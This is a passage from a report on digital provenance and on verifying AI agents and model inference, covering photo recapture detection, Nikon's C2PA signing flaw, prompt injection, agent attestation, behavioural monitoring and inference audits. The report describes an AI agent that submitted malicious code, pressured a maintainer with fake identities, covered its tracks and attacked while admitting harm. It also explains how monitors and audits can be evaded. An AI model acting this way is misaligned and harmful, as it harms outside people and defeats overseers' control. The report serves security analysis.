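
### Can people recognise a photograph of a screen?

Liu, Farrukh and colleagues tested this at the University of California, Irvine, and presented their paper, *Scoop* (2025), at the USENIX Security conference. They call a recapture "misleading" if the viewer can't see that a screen or print was involved, so a photograph that includes a television's frame is not misleading. Even a misleading recapture may be innocent, such as a close-up of a television showing a sports match.

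The researchers showed 43 adults 16 photographs, of which eight were originals and eight were recaptured from the screens of large, high-quality televisions. The participants were 24 years old on average, and most were graduate students. Each worked alone on the same 14-inch laptop, read definitions of "original" and "recaptured", and then labelled each photograph as one or the other.

The participants were right 50.15% of the time (95% confidence interval about 46% to 54%), about what they would have scored by guessing. They recognised 44% of the recaptured photographs, and most said afterwards that they had no confidence in their answers.

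The participants knew that some pictures were recaptures and were looking for them, so an unsuspecting reader would probably do worse. The study covered only 16 pictures, and all the participants were young adults at one university. A forensic specialist with the original file and plenty of time might do better, but the result is convincing for ordinary people scrolling through the news.

### Detecting recapture with a depth sensor

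Liu and colleagues also built Scoop, a system that looks for misleading recaptures on flat surfaces. It uses the depth sensors in some phones, which emit light and use its return to measure the distance to each part of the scene. These measurements can show that a television screen is flat even when the scene on it appears to have depth.

Flatness alone is not suspicious, because walls and floors are flat too. Scoop therefore compares two measurements:

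1. The phone takes the photograph and records a depth map at the same moment. The depth map becomes part of the signed record.
2. When somebody opens the photograph in a compatible viewer, a machine-learning model estimates depth from the picture alone, much as a person would.
3. The viewer divides the measured scene into surfaces and compares each one with the same area of the estimate.
4. If the sensor found a flat surface where the model sees a face or a row of shelves, the viewer marks the area in red.

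Scoop relies on the fact that photographs of screens can fool depth-estimation models. In early tests, a photograph of a television fooled every model the researchers tried, as long as the television's frame was out of shot. Scoop uses the model as a stand-in for a human viewer and looks for places where the sensor's readings conflict with the model's estimates.

The researchers collected 122 scenes for their evaluation, of which 78 were recaptures and 44 were ordinary. The recaptures used three televisions, a projector and life-size cardboard figures. Two phones captured every scene:

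| | Recaptures detected | Ordinary scenes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 14 Pro | 94.81% | About 2% (see below) |
| iPhone 14 Pro, coarser depth map | 90.91% | 17.78% |
| Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus | 74.03% | 17.78% |

The 95% and 74% that the paper's summary calls "accuracy" are the shares of recaptures that Scoop caught. The paper also gives the iPhone's false-alarm rate as 0.02%, which is impossible with 44 ordinary scenes because one false alarm would be more than 2%. The figure is probably the fraction 0.02 misprinted as a percentage.

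The two phones use different kinds of depth sensor, and the Samsung's works less well with reflections and complicated scenes. Resolution also matters. When the researchers reduced the iPhone's depth maps to roughly the Samsung's level of detail, the iPhone still detected most recaptures but produced as many false alarms as the Samsung.

On the 16 photographs from the user study, Scoop did far better than people. The iPhone version caught all eight recaptures, the Samsung version caught seven, and each wrongly flagged one original.

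False alarms would be a bigger problem in everyday use than these scores suggest, because hardly any real photographs are recaptures. If one signed photograph in a thousand were a misleading recapture, the Samsung version would flag about 178 ordinary pictures in a batch of a thousand and would probably flag the recapture. The iPhone version would flag about 20 ordinary pictures. A newspaper could look into 20 warnings, but the public would soon ignore them. Liu and colleagues present Scoop as a tool to help viewers judge for themselves whether a picture is genuine, though they have not yet tested whether the warnings help.

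Speed is another obstacle. Analysing one detailed iPhone photograph took 69 seconds on average, even with a powerful graphics card, compared with about four seconds for a Samsung photograph. Liu and colleagues had not optimised this step, and they suggest a server could do the analysis once and attach the result to the file.

Scoop cannot catch several kinds of recapture:

- If the fake itself looks flat, the sensor and the model agree. Liu and colleagues give the example of a digitally altered contract on a screen, and the cleaning firm's invoice would be the same.
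- The phones' sensors reach only about eight metres. The researchers consider this enough for most indoor scenes, because larger screens are very expensive.
- A life-size model with the right shape would have the right depth. Liu and colleagues did not test such models and make no claims about them.

They also assumed that the camera is secure and that nobody can alter the picture or its depth map before the camera signs them.

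Other checks can fail too. A signed time and place can expose a picture of an event that happened elsewhere, but many pictures don't suggest any particular time or place. Satellite positioning doesn't work indoors, and cheap tools can fake it. Earlier recapture detectors looked for the faint patterns a screen leaves in a photograph, but they had to learn each screen model's patterns, and new models keep appearing.

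Nobody in the Scoop tests tried to evade Scoop, so the scores do not show how it would do against a determined forger. *Chimera*, by Park, Vilesov and colleagues, presented at the same conference, describes a way to make digitally signed fake photographs that fool both recapture detectors and deepfake detectors.

Sony already sells a depth check through its Camera Verify service, which was limited to news organisations until it opened to individual photographers on 2 December 2026. They pay $24.99 a year for a licence to sign their still pictures. According to Stout, in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*, a report from the service can show that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject and not a flat picture or screen, although in some conditions the system can't tell. Sony states on its product page, *Camera Authenticity Solution*, that the service verifies how a photograph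 came about, not whether it shows what somebody claims it shows.

### Nikon's camera signs a picture it did not take

A signing camera can also have internal flaws. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released new firmware (built-in software) that brought Content Credentials to its Z6III, mainly for media organisations and creators who need highly trustworthy pictures. The company confirmed a flaw eight days later.

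The photographer Adam Horshack got a Z6III to sign a picture from another camera that had no certificate. In the following weeks he also got it to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, the signed file was an exact digital copy of the AI image, so the camera had not recaptured it through the lens.

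Horshack used his own cameras. A Z6III cost $2,697 at the time, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). He did not have to extract the signing key, because the camera applied it for him. The flaw was in Nikon's approved firmware, which the camera was running, so a remote attestation would have matched the approved measurement.

Nikon had a similar problem with its earlier Image Authentication Software. The company issued an advisory after outside analysts reported that the software could accept altered pictures as originals, according to The Digital Picture's *Nikon Posts Image Authentication Software Service Advisory*.

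Nikon suspended the new service immediately, but this only kept photographers from installing new certificates. A camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner did not connect it to Nikon's cloud service. Nikon then emailed its users that it would revoke every certificate issued since the launch, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* also reported. Honest photographers lost the proof attached to pictures they had already taken.

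Even then, some checkers kept accepting Horshack's files, because the available C2PA tools could check whether a certificate had been revoked but did not do so by default. When Horshack forced them to check, his fakes failed. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source tool, to make the check automatic.

Nikon switched off its own online verification for all its cameras, according to *heise online*, while other sites still accepted the files. Nikon could not change those sites' software. The authority behind Blu-ray had more control, because it could put a blacklist into effect through the new discs it licensed. A photograph can be checked with anyone's software, and the camera's maker controls hardly any of it.

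According to PetaPixel, Horshack thinks Nikon did everything it could. heise online wrote that the flaw had probably led to few fake photographs, because Content Credentials were still rare, but considered it serious because it affected the first link in the chain.

The service has not resumed. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) noted on 25 August 2026 that it was still disabled, and Stout reported the same on 2 December, almost fifteen months after the suspension. Meanwhile, Canon launched a system for news organisations in May 2026, and Leica builds signing into several of its cameras.

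### Why revocation is harder for photographs

C2PA's security guidance partly explains the checkers' behaviour. It allows the signing device to obtain proof of its certificate's status when it signs, so a viewer need not look it up later. Under the guidance, a record can also remain valid indefinitely, even if its certificate is later revoked.

The reason is that a genuine photograph from 2025 should not lose its proof if a thief steals the camera's key in 2027. A trusted time stamp can separate signatures made before the theft from those made after it. But the Z6III's flaw had existed since the service began, so there was no safe period to preserve.

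In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) made the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols, using version 2.2 of the standard. They found that someone could alter a signature's time stamp. They also found that checkers that followed the standard accepted records signed with certificates known to be compromised, which they attributed to inadequate revocation rules. Different checkers gave inconsistent results for the same files.

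Golaszewski and colleagues concluded that C2PA did not yet provide the guarantees needed for reliable use. Some of the improvements they suggested appeared in version 2.3 of the standard and in Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone.

### Better hardware behind the lens

Young and colleagues think that an ordinary offline camera cannot give high-confidence results, and that makers need to build secure enclaves into their devices. Until they do, a checker could at least treat well-protected and poorly protected cameras differently, because certificates under version 2.3 record how secure the signing device is. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider displaying only high-confidence results, or at least clearly mark the others.

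Another approach is to sign the picture inside the sensor chip that captures it. C2PA had already warned in its guidance that an attacker might feed false data to a camera between the lens and the processor that signs, and signing in the sensor would give an attacker much less opportunity to do that. It might well have prevented the Nikon failure too. Fernando Cardes, who helped develop such a chip, told PetaPixel that an attacker would have to tamper with it physically, which would make mass production of fakes "practically impossible".

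The headline of PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026) is too strong. A secure sensor would still sign a photograph of a television, because the light from the screen really did reach it. Liu and colleagues had already assumed such a trusted camera, and designed Scoop for the fakes that would still get through.

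## What an attested agent takes in, calls on and sends out

Even on perfectly secure hardware, an AI agent has the same kind of limit as a camera that signs a photograph of a screen, and the limit applies in more places. If nobody has stolen a key, the machine is where it should be, and the measurement covers the agent's code, weights and system prompt, then the attestation quote is true. But the agent still reads text that other people wrote, calls services that other people run, and sends out work that anyone can copy.

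*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of protected hardware for agents, outlines which parts of an agent a TEE can protect. The TEE can hold the model, the agent's local memory, its passwords and the code that checks each tool call. The databases the agent searches, its external storage and the services it calls are outside the TEE or only partly inside it. Protecting one component does not protect the others, and the survey found no established framework that covers an agent from end to end.

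### What the agent reads

The payment system in the invoice example can check that the agent received a particular invoice, but not that the cleaning took place. The source of a web page or a tool's reply may also be unclear. If the measured program fetches the page itself and checks the site's certificate, someone who has read the code can conclude that the page came from the real site. If software outside the TEE fetches it, the operator could change the page on the way, and the quote would correctly cover the changed text. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) includes tampering with inputs among the things a malicious host can do.

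Text can also change what the agent does next. An ordinary program's instructions are fixed code, separate from its data, but a language model receives both as text. It may therefore follow an instruction that an attacker has planted in a document, which is called prompt injection. Forough and colleagues mention EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let a single malicious email make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. Such an attack leaves the code, weights and system prompt unchanged, so the measurement would still match.

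*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a "hijacked authorized agent". The paper is about supercomputers that many researchers share, where an agent may read files that strangers can write to. A hijacked agent has its user's genuine credentials and permissions, so it passes every identity check. It can even send data out through its operator-approved, encrypted connection to the language model.

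*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) cites a dataset in which prompt injection succeeded in every trial against unprotected agents. That is a worst case, since filters would presumably have stopped some of the attacks, but no defence is complete.

### Tools gained after the measurement

Many agents can find and add tools while running, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The new tool may run on someone else's server, and adding it doesn't change the agent's own program. Zhou therefore argues that an attested agent "that silently acquires new tools remains a security threat".

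Zhou gives the example of an agent that is certified to write and test code and then acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its credentials stay valid under every scheme Zhou reviewed, although it can now do things that nobody approved. If the invoice agent gained a tool for sending payments, m could also stay the same, because m identifies the program and not everything the program can reach. A tool can also keep its name and version while its code changes, so checking names alone is not enough.

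Zhou wrote that no existing framework detects such changes. Nguyen and Husain's Agent Trust Infrastructure, published later, in November, partly addresses this by listing approved tools in an agent's credentials. But its checks ran only when a request first arrived, so they would not catch a tool that the agent gained later in the task.

Private code leaves another gap, whether the operator loads it after the measurement, as in Proof-of-Guardrail, or before. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that attestation alone cannot convince anyone that private code has a given safety property. It describes a compromise in which an auditor inspects the code and ties the findings to its hash, and the attestation shows that the running code has the same hash. The code stays private, but the relying party has to trust the audit, and the hash must cover whatever the operator loads later.

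### Services outside the boundary

The language model often runs outside the attested environment, as it did in Proof-of-Guardrail, so the quote doesn't cover how the model produced its answer. Grigor and colleagues observe that many deployed agents run only fairly light connecting code on their own host and call other companies' models and tools over the internet. In their own framework, they assume that every outside service behaves as specified and doesn't collude with the host.

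The service may be another agent. If the cleaning firm had an agent that confirmed each visit, the invoice agent's quote could cover the question and the reply, but not how the firm's agent reached it. Each agent could produce its own quote, but the relying party would then have to check all of them and how they fit together. Forough and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. Zhou proved a related result, that if nobody can verify the behaviour of one agent in the middle of a chain, verification fails for every agent after it.

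### What happens to the output

A hash ties a quote to the output, but recipients get the hash only if the people sharing the output pass it on. In *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, Goedecke describes a spreadsheet that ChatGPT made and marked as AI-generated. When the user copies its contents into a new file and saves it, the new file carries a record of human authorship. Goedecke adds that software can't detect someone retyping AI-generated text, except perhaps through statistical fingerprints, which have their own problems.

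A signing tool can also attach a misleading record to content. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced AI-generated images with valid Content Credentials that described them as edited by a person. The images also contained an invisible watermark, a pattern in the pixels that identified them as AI-generated. The credentials and the watermark both passed when software checked them separately. Nemecek and colleagues call this contradiction the "Integrity Clash".

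Researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available model, and added a watermark with Pixel Seal, a tool from Meta. They then signed each image twice, disclosing in one record that a model had made the image and listing only an edit in a photo editor in the other. The C2PA standard permits this omission because it does not require signers to disclose AI origin. The researchers produced the 500 misleading records without stealing a key or breaking encryption. All of these records were cryptographically valid, and all 500 images still had a readable watermark.

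They also submitted one of the images to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site. The site correctly labelled the image as AI-generated when the honest record was attached, but showed a human edit and no mention of AI when the misleading one was. In both cases its only warning was that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had issued the certificate themselves. C2PA calls such records valid but not trusted.

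Nemecek and colleagues say that a certificate from a recognised authority would remove the warning but not the contradiction. They also describe how a watermarked AI image could gain a record of human editing by passing through a product such as Adobe Photoshop. That seems plausible for an image that arrives without a record, but they signed all the test images with their own software. The experiment therefore shows what the standard allows and what the public site displays, but not what record Photoshop would write.

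As a remedy, Nemecek and colleagues propose checking the record and the watermark together and flagging any image where the two disagree. This method classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that the researchers had first compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The score was perfect partly because they controlled both the watermarking and the signing and tried only one kind of watermark. In practice, many AI images have no watermark. The researchers cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. They consider losing the watermark arguably more dangerous than having it contradict the record, because the misleading record is then the only evidence left.

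An AI agent can also pass on work it didn't produce. If the approved agent repeats a paragraph that another model wrote, the attestation quote will be valid, because that agent did return the paragraph.

### Why unsigned actions matter

A reader could take a valid quote to mean any of these:

- This action came from the approved model.
- Nothing here came from another model.
- The action was good.

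A quote can support the first statement if the measurement covers the weights and the code uses them. The statement that nothing came from another model also covers everything that arrived without a quote. A government contractor could use an approved agent for some of its work, providing a true quote for every action the agent takes, and use a banned model for the rest. The government would learn nothing from a missing quote if most of the contractor's legitimate work also lacked quotes.

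Goedecke considers it useless to sign only AI images, which is all that the EU's AI Act currently calls for. Someone who wants to pass off an AI image as a photograph can remove the signed record, and the result looks like almost every other picture online. FotoForensics, a site that analyses images, processes 900,000 a year. Roughly 600 of them are signed, and nearly all of those are AI-generated. Signatures will help once an unsigned photograph is "rare and suspicious". That would require every camera and phone to sign by default and every social network to keep the records, which Goedecke expects to take many years.

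The company in the invoice example owns its payment system, so it can start refusing every approval that lacks a valid quote tomorrow, without waiting for anyone else. An unapproved model could still write approvals, but none of them would move any money. The rule works because all payments go through one system that the company controls. Nobody has that kind of control over a contractor's emails, reports and internal decisions, many of which go to people who will never check a quote.

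Even with a strict rule, the company can't be sure that nothing came from another model, because the approved agent may be repeating another model's text. The company knows only that every payment went through the approved agent. To learn more, it would have to control what the agent reads.

The operator can also choose which genuine results to show. Grigor and colleagues write that a host can suppress an agent's outputs or disclose them selectively, which they call "cherrypicking", and that their framework doesn't prevent it. A customer who sees ten properly attested recommendations can't tell how many others the operator threw away. Their paper also reports that developers have impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain, and that others allegedly manipulated an agent's outputs to advertise crypto tokens or authorise salary payments. If users had refused any message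 without a quote, impersonation would have been much harder, but selective disclosure would not.

### When the approved model behaves badly

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full capabilities. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, as the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports.

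In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI (2026) reported in October that the attempt had caused no real-world harm.

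If these runs had been attested, a valid quote would have certified the conduct as the model's own. The weights would have been the right ones, and the hash would have matched the malicious code. The quote would have been of some use afterwards, because nobody could plausibly have blamed an intruder or a different model. But a project that accepted every contribution with a valid quote from Mythos 5 would have accepted the malicious code.

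A measurement of the full configuration might also have helped by showing that the filters were off, since a relying party could refuse to deal with any agent in that state. AISI stresses that the public cannot access the models in the configurations it tested, and that flaws in the exercise contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond the intended task to succeed. The agents also had no instruction to leave outsiders alone.

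AISI then investigated how far the model itself was at fault. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted the code. To the model's summary of its earlier work, they added up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

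Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven that the researchers compared often attacked even in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between what the models said and did was clear in just three. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, may have done better partly because it more often suspected that its behaviour was being tested. The instruction not to attack was also in a summary, whereas an operator would usually put it in the system prompt or the task. So we can't infer from the replays how often an agent would do this in ordinary use.

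They do affect how far an approval can be trusted. An examiner who asked Mythos 5 about the attack would often have got the right answer from a model that went on to attack. Attestation can show that the model in use is the one examined, but the examination may have missed the problem. Otsuka and colleagues add that the same weights can give different outputs for the same input, so they don't expect any credential to guarantee what an agent will do next.

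### Signed inputs

One response to doubtful inputs is to have somebody sign them. Grigor and colleagues use "Web Proofs", notarised records of an encrypted web session, which let a third party check what a website or model service sent to the agent. The agent's host can't alter the reply without invalidating the proof. In their tests, the overhead was typically less than three times that of a direct call. For public data such as market prices, they found that using a small attested program to fetch the data is often sufficient and adds less overhead. They combined the two methods in a trading agent that produces proofs for each decision. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) similarly proposes a proof for each turn of a conversation, covering the replies from outside services and what the agent did with them.

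*Notarized Agents* (2026) instead has each service that the agent contacts sign a receipt for the interaction, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. The owner then has a record that the agent's operator can't quietly rewrite. In the AISI incident, receipts from GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, would have given the institute an independent account of the fake identities and the malicious submission. The receipts would not have prevented either, and the owner gets no receipts from services that don't take part.

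Signed inputs would make a forged invoice detectable if the cleaning firm signed its real ones. They wouldn't reveal that the firm had charged for a visit it never made. They also wouldn't stop prompt injection, because a page from a genuine website can contain a planted instruction, and the proof would correctly show that the site had sent it.

### Measured tools

Zhou proposes putting a hash of the agent's complete list of tools in its certificate. Whenever the agent requests access, the verifier hashes the agent's current list of tools and compares the result with the hash in the certificate. If the agent has gained, lost or changed a tool, the hashes differ, and the agent gets no access until a person or organisation has authorised the new list. Ordinary changes, such as a new message from the user, don't affect the hash. The simpler of Zhou's two versions takes about 97 microseconds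 to verify, which is fast enough to run on every request.

This addresses a weakness that Zhou found in *Binding Agent ID*, which ties an agent's identity to its program but leaves out tools that the agent acquires while running. For an open-source tool, the hash covers the source code. For a closed-source one, it covers only the public description (the name, version and request format), so the company behind the tool could change what it does without changing the hash. The comparison also depends on the verifier receiving an up-to-date list of current tools, so a dishonest operator must not be able to supply an old one. An agent can also do harm with approved tools. Mythos 5 needed little more than an internet connection, which AISI had deliberately given it.

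### Attesting behaviour as well as code

Li and colleagues propose AEGIS, a system that watches what agents do. It gives each agent a signed list of limits drawn from its task, covering the files it may open, the network addresses it may contact, the tools it may use and the amount of data it may send. A monitor on each computer records the agent's requests to the operating system and regularly sends signed evidence to a central verifier. If the agent breaks a limit, AEGIS can slow it down, withdraw its access or shut it down. The verifier also compares agents with one another, because two of them could move data in steps that each look harmless.

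In tests on real hardware, with reports every second, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack the researchers implemented, with a median delay of less than a second, and raised no false alarms on the legitimate work they tried. In a separate comparison, the limits alone caught 75% of the attacks, and AEGIS reached 100% only after the researchers added a list of known attack patterns. An attacker with a new method might therefore evade detection more often than the headline result suggests. An agent can also do something irreversible before AEGIS detects an attack, even if the delay is less than a second.

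How AISI discovered its incident gives this approach some support. The first sign was behaviour, namely data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. General security monitoring picked it up on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned actions. AISI has since begun adding monitoring that can flag or block such actions as they happen, and finer controls on internet access.

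Watching actions also avoids a problem with watching a model's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently justified its attacks by claiming, on poor grounds, that the targets were simulated. They warn that a monitor that reads this reasoning may accept the excuse. AEGIS would avoid this problem because it checks the agent's actions against limits, whatever the agent's reasons.

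But somebody has to write the right limits. AISI had opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools. If its limits had allowed GitHub for that purpose, a list of permitted addresses would have allowed a malicious submission to GitHub as well as a download. In the invoice example, a limit of $5,000 would stop an approval for $48,000 but let through a false one for $4,800.

AEGIS also depends on an honest operator. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker has not compromised the verifier or the systems that manage the computers. That assumption suits a research centre protecting itself from hijacked agents. But a contractor that has to convince a government would run the monitor on its own machines, so the government would also need an attestation of the monitor and some say in the limits it enforces.

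## Checking the computation instead of the machine

When a contractor attests its own servers, the government must rely on a key inside a machine the contractor controls. A checker can instead check the model's work by repeating the computation, testing the service with its own questions, or requiring a mathematical proof. None of these methods depends on a secret in the operator's hardware, so nobody can defeat them by extracting one, as researchers did with SGX.

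### Why two honest runs can differ

A checker re-runs the invoice agent's decision by giving the approved model the recorded invoice, contract and system prompt, then compares the model's answer with the one the operator reported. If the agent used tools, the checker has to use their recorded replies, because calling the tools again could return something different or send a second payment.

An honest operator's answer may still differ from the checker's. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and the software usually picks one of the likely ones partly at random.

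Outputs can differ even without random picking. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on its type, its software and how many other requests it is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks, and all the later text may then change. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with random picking switched off and produced 80 different outputs.

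Some developers remove the differences by fixing the order of the arithmetic. In the tests that *EigenAI* (2026) reports, this slowed the model by about 2%. Outputs always matched between two machines with the same type of GPU, but never between an A100 and the newer H100. The system in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) makes the main computations identical across GPU types too. In *LLM-42* (2026), the server instead generates text at full speed, recomputes it in a fixed order and discards any token that changes.

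*Vosti* (2026) requires the same model, settings, prompt and random state to give scores that are identical to the last bit, whatever else the server is doing. A checker could then simply compare hashes, but only if the operator had adopted software that meets this standard.

### Setting a tolerance

The alternative is to accept small differences and decide how small they must be. Karvonen and colleagues start by removing the randomness. Many systems pick a token by adding random noise to each score and taking the highest total:

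total = score + T × noise

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the noise matters. The software generates the noise from a starting number called a seed. If the checker uses the same seed, it gets the same noise, and only rounding differences remain. In the researchers' tests, more than 98% of tokens then matched. Where a token doesn't match, the checker measures how far off it was:

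gap = total of the checker's token − total of the operator's token

Suppose the checker's totals are 9.31 for "approve" and 9.30 for "reject". An honest operator could have got either answer because of rounding, so the check can't show which one the model gave. If the totals were 9.31 and 4.00, rounding would be very unlikely to explain "reject".

To set the tolerance, Karvonen and colleagues collected gaps from honest runs on several set-ups and flagged operators whose average gap was clearly larger. With about 300 tokens, this test almost perfectly identified a model that had been quantised to 4 bits (its weights rounded heavily to save memory). Detecting subtler shortcuts took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The invoice agent's "approve, $4,800" is only a few tokens long, so the checker would need many such decisions to notice a slightly degraded model. A reversed decision might stand out on its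 own if the model had strongly preferred the other answer.

Somebody also has to decide which set-ups count as honest. One common program for running models differed from the reference about as much as a real cost-cutting measure did, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis. For one model, the standard test could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when both sides used the same set-up, but not when the tolerance was widened to accept two types of GPU. A checker that accepts more kinds of hardware therefore gives a dishonest operator more room to change the computation without being detected.

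*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) uses a TEE to check a GPU's work. It follows a simpler rule and sets the tolerance at twice the largest error in clean runs.

### Fingerprints from inside the model

A checker can learn more from activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes to produce each token. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the operator record the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest because rounding disturbs them least. Each record is only 258 bytes. The checker then runs the model over the finished text in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token, and compares the resulting activations with the recorded ones.

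The checker rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in scale, or if their remaining digits differ too much on average. Honest runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 mismatches. Secretly changing the system prompt produced at least 67, even when the change was a short instruction to praise tacos. TOPLOC classified every run correctly in these tests, but Ong and colleagues had chosen the limits after studying errors from the same experiments. They expect small changes to a prompt or light retraining to be much harder to detect.

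A more serious weakness of TOPLOC for agents is that it does not show that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an operator could take any text, run the right model over it and obtain a perfect fingerprint. An approval typed by a person would pass. They recommend combining fingerprints with the seed-based test, which checks how the operator picked each token.

A project that trained a model on outsiders' computers has used TOPLOC. According to *INTELLECT-2* (2025), checking text can be up to 100 times faster than generating it, and the project can reduce the work further by checking a random selection. Contributors earn rewards for valid work and face penalties for invalid work, and they don't know which pieces the project will check.

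The seed-based test and TOPLOC both require the model's weights, so for a closed model, only the developer, or someone the developer trusts with the weights, can run them. Zhou instead re-ran nine models through online services at temperature zero and counted how many characters matched in the same position. Repeated answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched at 98.7% of positions, but those from Kimi K2.5 matched at only 16.9%, not far above the 11.4% average for different models. This measure is harsh, since one extra character early on shifts everything after it, but the results show that some services are poor candidates for re-running.

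### Auditing a service from outside

A customer without the weights can still ask a service questions and see whether it behaves like the advertised model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several such audits against providers that were trying to save money without being caught:

| Audit | Where substitution went undetected |
|---|---|
| A classifier trained to recognise each model's style | Quantised versions, where it did no better than guessing |
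| Asking the model what it is | Quantised versions, and models told to give another name |
| Comparing scores on standard tests | Quantised versions, whose scores were usually close to the original's |
| Comparing many answers statistically | Services that used a quantised model for 20% of requests |

The last of these audits compared the service's answers to 25 prompts with those of a trusted copy of the model. When the quantised model supplied a fifth of the answers, the audit raised an alarm about 5% of the time, as often as it would for an honest provider. For smaller models, it rarely detected even a complete switch. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

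Cai and colleagues got a stronger signal from log probabilities, which show how likely each token was under the model. But these values vary somewhat between machines, and several large providers did not supply them in March 2025. The researchers concluded that no software method available to customers was reliable against a determined provider.

Audits have since become inexpensive. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) audits companies that resell access to other firms' models. The auditor asks five simple questions, such as a request to choose a random number, 50 times each. Models give some answers more often than others, so the auditor counts each answer and compares the counts with those from a trusted service. The method gives most weight to the questions that reveal the biggest differences, so that uninformative questions do not hide the substitution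 of another model.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 current models, substituting each one for every other. For the four advertised models they studied in most detail, the verdict was right more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus at most $0.96 to collect the trusted answers, which later audits can reuse.

These results do not overturn the earlier conclusion. The tests substituted a different model, whereas Cai and colleagues found quantised copies and partial substitution hardest to detect. A hidden system prompt or altered setting can also trigger an alarm even when the model is the right one. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a reseller might recognise the questions and answer them with the advertised model.

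Passing an audit says little about rare behaviour, either. Zhou calculates that if a model passes n randomly chosen tests, the share of requests on which it would fail is, with 99% confidence, at most:

1 − 0.01^(1/n)

After passing 50 tests, the service could still fail on up to 8.8% of requests. Lowering that limit below 0.1% would take about 4,600 passed tests. Even a perfect audit of the service on Tuesday would not show which model approved an invoice on Wednesday.

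### SVIP and its changing secrets

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) checks every request, but again depends on a secret. It is for platforms that connect customers with small firms renting out computers. The platform trains a small network that turns the advertised model's activations into a short code. For each request, the provider returns this code with its answer, and the customer's software tests whether the code fits the prompt.

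An early version of SVIP had no secret, so a provider could fake the code 99.9% of the time without running any model. In the full version, the platform gives each customer a secret that affects which code is correct, and gives the provider only an encoded form of it. Checking takes less than 0.01 seconds. In tests with models of 13 to 70 billion parameters, SVIP wrongly flagged an honest provider on 3.0% to 4.4% of requests and accepted a smaller model on less than 3% of requests. Combining results from 30 requests makes both kinds of error very rare, if the errors are independent.

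The provider doesn't hold the secret, so nobody can extract it from the provider's hardware. But the provider can pose as a customer to collect secrets, or learn to imitate the codes from past requests. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest replacing each secret after 400 to 600 requests and retraining the system after 200,000 secrets. Satellite television companies similarly limited piracy by changing their keys. The suggested limits are fairly lenient toward attackers, because the researchers counted a model as resistant until an attack succeeded half the time.

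SVIP uses activations computed as the model processes the prompt. It can therefore show that the provider ran the advertised model on the prompt, but not that this model generated the answer.

### Proving an output without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an output while keeping its weights private. It depends on the fact that checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose an operator claims that Y = W × X, where W contains weights. A checker can choose a random row of numbers, r, and test whether:

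r × Y = (r × W) × X

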